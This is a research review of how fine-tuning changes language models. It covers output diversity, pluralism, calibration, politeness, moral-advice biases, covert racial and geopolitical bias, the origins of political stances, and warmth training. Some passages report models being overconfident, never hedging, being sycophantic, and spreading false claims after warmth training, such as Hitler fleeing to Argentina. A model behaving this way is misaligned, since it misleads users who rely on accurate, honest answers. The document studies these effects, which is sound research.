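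$$\text{PerInput}_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{AcrossInput}_D(\pi) = D\big(\{O_1[1], \dots, O_N[1]\}\big)$$

where $O_i[1]$ is the first answer in each set. Per-input diversity is low if a model gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Across-input diversity is low if its answers to different questions resemble one another, for example because they share an opening and a layout.

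Kirk and colleagues trained a LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both versions. RLHF greatly reduced the variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. Variety across different posts also fell, but by much less. A third score, which counts contradictions between summaries, hardly changed, which is good for summaries of the same post because they should not contradict each other.

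According to the formula for the RLHF optimum, raising β should preserve more variety by keeping the model closer to its SFT version. When Kirk and colleagues tried this, the summaries got worse and per-input diversity fell further, so the idealised formula is a poor guide to variety here. They also found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF in early tests on general instructions. They suspect their scores don't work well on long answers, so the result is solid for short summaries but uncertain for the kind of advice people ask chatbots for.

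Newer models also lose variety. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 and used the same three scores. Diversity of meaning, which is 0 if all the summaries of a text mean the same, was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. It fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 when a larger "teacher" model wrote the preferred answers for DPO and similar methods. Reinforcement learning with teacher-made data kept it higher, at 0.22 to 0.25, perhaps because the model then trains on its own outputs.

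The models trained on the teacher's answers had also learned a template. Their summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football refereeing all began "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author" argues or describes. This pattern appeared in about 10% of their summaries, close to the teacher's rate, but in only 0.2% of human ones. A language model acting as judge still preferred the DPO model's news summaries to human ones 78.5% of the time, up from 58.1% without the teacher's data. The judge evaluated one summary at a time, so it could not detect repetition across summaries. Since developers now train many assistants on text from other models, some of the sameness people blame on preference optimisation may be copied from a teacher.

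### Many short answers or one long one

Less variety is not always a loss. A model that gives ten different answers to a sum is worse than one that gives the right answer ten times. The dispute is about questions with several reasonable answers, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, provide the terms for it. A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. It has *Overton pluralism* if a single response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.)

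Sorensen and colleagues argue that standard fine-tuning reduces distributional pluralism. Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce how often people write different things, while RLHF fits it to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, agree that tuning narrows the range of answers but dispute how much useful content disappears. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, five times each. Similarity between a model's answers, measured by the share of word stems they had in common, rose from 0.17 in the base version to 0.36 in the chat version, while the average answer grew from 37 words to 412. Longer answers may share more words because of their length, but that can't explain the whole increase, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words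 and had a higher similarity of 0.45.

Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 classify each answer's position. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides and was more consistent from one sample to the next. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's answers was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. The content the chat model left out was mostly unhelpful.

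An invented example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose ten people ask whether to repair or replace a ten-year-old car. A base model tells five to repair it because that is cheaper, and three to replace it because new cars are safer. It tells one to sell it and take the bus, and gives the last a list of car dealers. A tuned model gives all ten the same long answer, which compares the cost of repairs with the safety of a newer car and suggests getting a quote.

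Anyone who reads only one answer is better off with the tuned model, because they get both main considerations instead of one at random. But they can't tell how common each view is, since the long answer doesn't show that "repair" came up more often than "replace". The tuned model also never mentions the bus, which one person in ten would have heard about from the base model. Lake and colleagues' method would count that omission as a loss only if GPT-4 rated the suggestion helpful. GPT-4 is also a tuned model, and might underrate the same unusual answers that tuning removes.

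Presenting both sides can also be a fault. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance if a model treats too many answers as reasonable. If a user asks whether garlic oil cures ear infections, "no" is a more helpful answer than a survey of opinion.

Researchers disagree partly because they define variety differently. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes counting differences in meaning only among answers that pass a quality threshold, which would exclude the list of car dealers. It measures variety in words and sentence structure separately, and does find less of that in preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning.

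### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the ten car owners used ten different chatbots, they would regain less variety than one might hope. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar these were. Unrelated texts typically score 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones score 1.

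Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to form two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

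These scores make the convergence look greater than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found that pairs with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

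The metaphors also turned out to form one main group rather than two. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rare images. This corrects the description, but the models look hardly more varied to someone who wants a fresh metaphor. There are no human answers for comparison, and people might choose the river nearly as often, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

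Rewording the request reduced repetition a little. The most effective prompts, such as one that asked for startling imagery, lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Neither study compared base models with their tuned versions, so the results don't show how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data and contamination with other models' text among the possible causes. Raters' preference for familiar wording may also contribute.

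### Politeness

Fine-tuning also affects how a model balances honesty against kindness. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of a cake that deserves one star out of five. "Terrible" is accurate, "good" is kind, and "not amazing" is a compromise. Cognitive scientists have a model of how people make such choices, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2020. It gives each possible phrase $u$ a total utility, given the speaker's true opinion $s$:

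$$U_{\text{total}}(u; s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u; s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The speaker chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U_{\text{total}}}$, so a higher α makes the speaker more likely to choose the phrase with the highest total utility. The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that a listener assigns to the true opinion after hearing the phrase. The social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the rating the listener would infer from the phrase, since a higher rating is nicer to hear. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the phrase makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights ω represent how much the speaker cares about each utility.

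The table shows the cake example with made-up numbers for the listener and omits the presentational term for simplicity. The last three columns give the total utility for different weights on information and kindness.

| Phrase | Listener's probability of one star | Rating the listener infers | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.45 and 0.55 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.20** | 0.56 | 0.77 |
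| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.2 | −0.18 | **0.67** | 1.18 |
| "Good" | 2% | 4.0 | −1.54 | 0.44 | **1.63** |

The best phrase for describing bad work changes from "terrible" to "not amazing" to "good" as the speaker gives more weight to kindness. Yoon and colleagues found that people asked to be both informative and kind favoured indirect phrases like "not amazing".

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had language models choose among eight phrases in scenarios like this one, then worked backwards to estimate the weights that would best explain the choices. To study training, they tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods, DPO and a standard form of RLHF. They tested all eight combinations at regular intervals during training.

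The weight the models put on values such as kindness and information changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, led to more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset meant to promote truthfulness and instruction-following. But the starting model mattered more than the dataset or the training method. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout training, and the two did not converge.

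This resembles the finding that reward models keep some of the values of the models they come from, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining. Both starting models had already been through their developers' own fine-tuning, which could explain the lasting difference. The comparison between methods is also flawed because the reward model had been trained on parts of both datasets, which probably made the results more alike. Choosing from eight phrases is also a narrow test. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that models of this kind have mostly explained choices among a few fixed phrases, while people writing freely have many more ways to be tactful.

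### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a base model answers ten questions, five with 80% confidence and five with 60%. If it gets four of the first five and three of the second five right, its calibration is perfect, although it got three questions wrong. Suppose the tuned version answers all ten with 95% confidence and gets eight right. It is more accurate than the base model but overconfident by 15 percentage points.

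The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. In the example, the error rises from 0 to 0.15. "Confidence" may mean the probability a model assigns to an answer, the share of repeated samples that agree with it, or the certainty expressed in the model's answer. Most comparisons of base and tuned models use one of the first two, which ordinary users never see.

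*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report with first observing that RLHF had harmed a model's calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised the expected calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the questions in the chat format, as real products do, brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8%.

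One explanation is the training objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that next-word prediction should teach a model to give each answer, however it is worded, about as often as that answer is right. A model that gives an answer 60% of the time when the data support it 90% of the time could lower its loss by giving it more often. The theory covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, on questions like those in the training data, and only applies if the model can tell from the question how often it would give each answer. It offers no such guarantee for reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without requiring their probabilities to match how often they are right. If training turns a 60-40 split between two answers into 92-8, and the first answer is still right only 60% of the time, the model has become badly overconfident.

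Another explanation is that developers reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A blind guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 points on average, so a developer who trains for high scores has a reason to discourage models from admitting they don't know.

Tuned models' answers may also depend more on how a user phrases a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on rephrased questions. The base model was already well calibrated on individual phrasings, whereas more of the variation in the chat model's answers came from changes in wording. Someone who asks the chat model the same question in different words could therefore get two different answers, each with high confidence.

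The damage to calibration seems at least partly reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes it to the way preference tuning concentrates a model's probability on one option, right or wrong. The paper proposes a further round of fine-tuning that takes calibration into account, and reports that this restores calibration in typical preference-tuned models without reducing performance.

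Better probabilities help readers only if they affect the wording. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether they do in five Gemini and GPT models. They compared how decisive each answer sounded with how often 20 further answers to the same question contradicted it. On their scale, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 and one whose wording matches its consistency scores 1. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. When told to hedge if uncertain, the best reached 0.70, but many of the hedges were on answers the model gave consistently.

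The test included only finished tuned models, so it cannot show that fine-tuning caused the mismatch. Fine-tuning is a plausible cause because Zhou and colleagues found that base models hedge more, but frequent hedges are useful only if they appear on answers likely to be wrong.

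## Base and tuned models compared: opinions, moral advice and statements about groups

Fine-tuning can also change which side a model takes on questions that no fact settles, such as whether to report a colleague or whether a country was right to shoot down a plane. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and which stage of training causes it.

### Moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports two biases in the advice of several chatbots. The models leaned towards whichever option meant doing nothing, and most of them also leaned towards the word "no". The study tested them with questions that can be asked in opposite ways. For example, someone on an important call whose roommate runs into serious trouble could ask "Should I leave the call to help?" or "Should I stay on the call?" A consistent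 adviser who answers "no" to one question should answer "yes" to the other.

Asking both ways separates the two biases. Imagine that a model endorses leaving the call 20% of the time when that takes a "yes", and 40% of the time when it takes a "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, summarises such pairs with two quantities:

$$\text{stance} = p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1, \qquad \text{pull} = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$$

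Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the chance that the model endorses an option when answering "yes" endorses it, and $p_{\text{no}}$ is the chance that it does so when answering "no" endorses it. The stance and the pull both run from −1 to 1. In the example, the stance is −0.4, a lean towards staying on the call, and the pull is −0.2, a lean towards answering "no".

Cheung and colleagues first compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The questions included 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. People tend to prefer inaction in moral dilemmas, and the models preferred it more strongly. In the conflicts, people chose the altruistic option about half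 the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

Two preregistered studies, with 474 and 491 people, found both biases again. The larger study used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media.

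To look for the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed the two biases. Centaur is a useful control because it was fine-tuned without developing them, although a model trained on people's answers should be expected to behave like people. The base model's result is harder to interpret because its answers may have been erratic, and a model that picked at random would have a stance and a pull of zero. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise from" chat tuning, which seems right for evidence from one model family.

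Base models generally seem to resemble people more closely than tuned models do. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a comparison that used data from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments. Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families predicted people's behavior better than their tuned versions did.

Huang's tests of newer models suggest that much of the "no" bias comes from the answer format. In a yes-or-no question, "no" is a rejection, a particular word and usually the second option. Huang varied these independently in 20 moral dilemmas, using ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and 1.35 million trials. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91, close to the maximum. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21. When neutral labels such as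 A and B replaced the words, the model had no clear lean towards rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the ordinary test, with a pull of −0.08, but leaned towards approving by 0.42 with neutral labels.

A one-word "no" from such a model is therefore poor evidence of its moral position, though it could still mislead the person who asked. Written advice is probably less affected. When Huang had models state their decisions in free text, the decisions largely agreed with the same models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). Huang tested no base models, and the results don't explain the bias towards inaction. Maier told Dolan that the team had not studied how users react to the advice, so it is also unclear whether any of this sways people.

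### Cognitive biases and pretraining

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about where such biases come from. The researchers tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction dataset (the example answers for SFT) and on the other's, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They measured 32 biases known from psychology. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what level of resources to allocate to some purpose, both with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

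The results suggest that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data, because models with the same base had more similar scores than models tuned on the same data. On average, a model's scores were about 11% closer to those of models with the same base than to those of models with the other base. The difference was only about 4% when models were grouped by instruction data, and about 1% when they were grouped at random. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned also grouped by base model.

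This is good evidence that a base model's biases persist through SFT, but it conflicts less with Cheung and colleagues' result than it seems. The experiment compares tuned models with one another, so it can't detect a change that every dataset causes. Suppose one base model has an inaction bias of 0.1, another has 0.3, and any chat training adds 0.4. The tuned models then score 0.5 and 0.7, whichever dataset is used. They group perfectly by base model, although most of the bias in each came from tuning. Comparing each model before and after tuning would reveal this. The experiment also covered only SFT, whereas Llama 3.1's chat model had been through preference optimisation as well.

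In the repeated runs, some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, even though the base model and the data were the same. Anyone who compares a base model with the single tuned version that its developer released could therefore mistake chance variation between runs for an effect of tuning.

### Race

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that asking a model directly what it thinks of a group is a poor test of bias. They gave 12 models texts in African American English and Standardized American English and asked what the speakers were like, without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up".

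GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated the African American English texts with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Overall, the models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. These stereotypes were more negative than any psychologists had measured in Americans since such studies began in 1933. Yet when Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name, the models described them much more positively. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Their strongest stereotypes were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when only the dialect indicated it.

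Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it. However, the models they tested are now several years old and differed in size and pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made a more controlled comparison between the base and tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Two tests measured bias in the base model and the tuned one. In the explicit test, the model rates how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". An unbiased model should almost never agree. In the implicit test, the model is given the same words and pairs them itself. An unbiased model should pair "black" with the weapon, or with guilt or an unpleasant word, about half the time. Biased answers on the explicit test fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.13% in the tuned one, but on the implicit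 test they rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Sun and colleagues propose that the tuned model no longer treats the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as racial, so nothing triggers the restraint it learned in safety training. The tuned model's other answers fit this explanation. The implicit figure was only 38.5% when the prompt used names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake. It was 93.6% when the prompt made clear that the words were colours, about the same as with no context.

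They then looked inside the smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions. As a model processes a word, it builds up an internal representation, a long list of numbers, which depends on the surrounding text. The researchers saved the representation of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and pasted it over the blank in a new question: "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color." If the word had registered as a colour, the probability of "color" should rise. They summarised the effect as

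$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the change in that answer's probability, averaged over the model's layers. A positive score means that the model treated the word more as a colour. The base model scored −0.02, close to neutral. The tuned model scored 0.19 on the ambiguous prompts, the same as on prompts that were plainly about colour, and −0.35 on prompts with names.

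When Sun and colleagues replaced the tuned model's representations of "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", the implicit figure fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations alone, although the researchers never directly observed recognition of race triggering restraint.

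The meaning of the 91.4% figure depends on what counts as racial bias. If the tuned model reads "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with guilt because of colour symbolism, without associating guilt with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but it is broad. With names, which were a much clearer racial cue, the tuned model leaned slightly the other way. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect results are more worrying because the models were judging a person.

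The fall in explicit bias may not be general either. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts. The 70-billion-parameter base model did so for 49.6%, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so its result may partly reflect trouble with the rating task.

### Countries

The nationality of a model's developer might affect how the model judges disputes between countries. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each question described an incident between two countries, and the model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. In one incident, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down. A says the aircraft entered because of a navigation error,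 and B says it entered deliberately.

The researchers wrote 79 such scenarios and filled them with 28 pairs of countries. They swapped which country was the aggressor and the order in which the countries appeared, so that a tendency to choose the first option would cancel out. They asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed between the two questions.

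Preferences are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China. Zero means even odds, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 (odds of 0.86 to 1), and the tuned version scored +2.91 (about 18 to 1). The table converts the results for the Chinese models into approximate probabilities.

| Model and developer | Log-odds, base | Log-odds, tuned | Chance of siding with China, base | Chance of siding with China, tuned |
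|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 46% | 95% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 19% | 48% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 44% | 54% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 38% | 33% |

The three Western models all moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04 log-odds. Six of the seven developers' models therefore moved in the direction one might expect from the developer's home country, with Yi as the exception. This is weak evidence of a general pattern. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen's shift was much larger than the others. GLM's inclusion is doubtful because its base version behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instructions. Without GLM, the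 count is five of six, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

Qwen's own shift is much better established. It persisted when the question was reworded, and a system prompt asking for neutrality only reduced the preference from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. It also appeared with invented countries, where Qwen rated "Zhaodong", a Chinese-sounding name, highest and "Bretherland", an English-sounding one, lowest.

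The 18-to-1 figure comes from a forced choice with no reasoning, which isn't how most people would ask. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, it favoured China by only 0.84 log-odds, or about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country.

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates after pretraining, mainly because the six base models other than GLM were close to neutral. But all six leaned slightly against China. Their log-odds ranged from −0.15 to −0.73, and −0.73 means odds of about two to one against. A base model might also have preferences that this test doesn't detect. The test uses the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word, and the Mistral base model gave the two a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its apparent preference comes from a tiny fraction of what it might have written. Bladon and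 Bent acknowledge that part of tuning's effect might be to make existing preferences measurable. They consider this less likely for Qwen, whose base model gave nearly all its probability to the two letters and still showed no clear preference.

Some models' opinions changed with the language of the question. The tuned model from Mistral, a French company, disfavoured France when asked in English (−1.46) but favoured it when asked in French (+0.45). Switching from English to Chinese made five of the seven tuned models more favourable to China, but the change was not reliably larger than in the base models.

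### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of fine-tuning caused the shifts, because the developers had released only the first and last versions of the models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied models with more open training data and concluded that political opinions originate before fine-tuning. They used language models to classify samples of the training documents for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Every dataset had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the pretraining data, 6.28 to 1 in OLMo 3's SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in its DPO data.

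They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one on free childcare. Each model gave 2,160 answers per statement, across different wordings and instructions. The researchers combined these answers into a score from −1 to 1 on each of eight issues, and scored the training documents on the same issues. OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 had a statistically significant stance on six of the eight issues before any fine-tuning, and Pythia on four. SFT and DPO changed the strength of OLMo 3's stances but not their direction.

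The models' stances closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 or 0.92 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining had established the match.

The correlations alone aren't enough to support that conclusion. The datasets mostly take the same sides, so a model that had learned its opinions from one of them would also match the others. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong an opinion is. If a base model's scores on three issues are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 and tuning changes them to 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, their correlation with any dataset stays the same, although the tuned model's opinions are four times as strong. Ceron and colleagues do find that the SFT data took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining data on five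 of the eight issues. Their results are consistent with pretraining setting the direction of a model's opinions and SFT strengthening them, but they have data from every stage for only one model family.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two SFT datasets and then applied preference optimisation. At regular intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

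SFT had a large and early effect, although neither of the two datasets used was meant to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability got close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca consists of machine-written examples, of which 67% took a supportive position. Training on it raised support by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged.

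Preference optimisation on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and by 27 points with SimPO, a method similar to DPO, but by only 1 point with DPO itself.

The changes are probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ in style. Choosing between two neutral answers about immigration, for example, does not train the model to take a side. To check this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. When the data favoured support, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points in the smallest Llama model and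 SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO had no effect. PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so their results probably differ because of the settings and how close each run came to it. PPO produced larger shifts when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

Preference optimisation can change opinions substantially if the data contain disagreement. This matters for commercial models, whose preference data are mostly secret. For the same reason, a political slant in a reward model may have little effect on the final model if the answers it compares in training hardly differ politically.

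Evidence from a commercial developer also points to SFT. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers applied only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the production models. The SFT-only and production versions behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, a programming task that encourages cheating, and 50,000 real user prompts. The later training stages therefore seem to have added little to these behaviours. The researchers don't extend the finding to other model families, and they published no scores for the base models, so the experiment can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. The experiment also tested safety behaviour rather than political opinions, and a later stage could change a model's views on taxes without changing which requests it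 refuses.

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they varied. *Planted in Pretraining* found that the choice of instruction data mattered less than the base model, while *Value Drifts* found that it mattered a great deal. But *Value Drifts* used WildChat and Alpaca, which take very different positions on the questions it tested, and the instruction datasets in *Planted in Pretraining* may have differed much less. A stage of training will look unimportant in any experiment that hardly varies it. *Planted in Pretraining* did use models that had shown opposite biases after tuning, on two of the 32 measures. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, though, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model, so the contrast probably came from the base models rather than the datasets. *Value Drifts* also deliberately left out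 pretraining, so its finding that SFT "generally establishes a model's values" compares SFT only with preference optimisation.

The training stages are also not fully separate. WildChat's neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. A model that learns neutrality from WildChat learns it through SFT, but that neutrality may have originated in OpenAI's preference optimisation.

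Studies disagree about how far base models have preferences. Bladon and Bent found little preference between countries before tuning, while Ceron and colleagues found political stances in most base models. The topics differ, and web text may be more one-sided about childcare or the environment than about border incidents between arbitrary pairs of countries. Bladon and Bent read the probabilities of a single letter, whereas Ceron and colleagues averaged thousands of sampled answers, which detects weak preferences better. Even so, Ceron and colleagues describe the base models' stances as rather weak, and the six base models that Bladon and Bent call near neutral all lean the same way. Both results are compatible with weak preferences that tuning can strengthen, and the Qwen results suggest that tuning can sometimes create a preference where there was almost none. Bladon and Bent propose running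 their test on staged checkpoints, such as OLMo's, to find out when a preference between countries first appears.

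## Experiments that train models to be warm, approved of or harmless

To isolate the effect of one training goal, researchers have to train the models themselves. In the experiments below, they trained models to be warm, win approval or avoid harm, then measured what else changed.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier tone makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's answers. Their instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every fact but write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, informal language and an inclusive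 "we".

The researchers then used SFT to train two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. All five models had already been fine-tuned by their developers, so the experiment compares ordinary assistants with warmer versions of them. To track warmth, the researchers used GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely a text was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". This score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models at that point. Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

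The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The researchers used 500 questions from each set except disinformation, which has only 125. They reworded the medical exam questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o accepted any answer that contained the correct information anywhere in it.

Warm models made more errors on all four tests: 8.6 percentage points more on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Some errors were serious. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral Small replied that many believe he escaped and that declassified US documents support the idea, while the original model answered that he killed himself in his bunker (University of Oxford,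 *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*). Another warm model, asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, replied that it "can sometimes provide relief" (Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, 2026).

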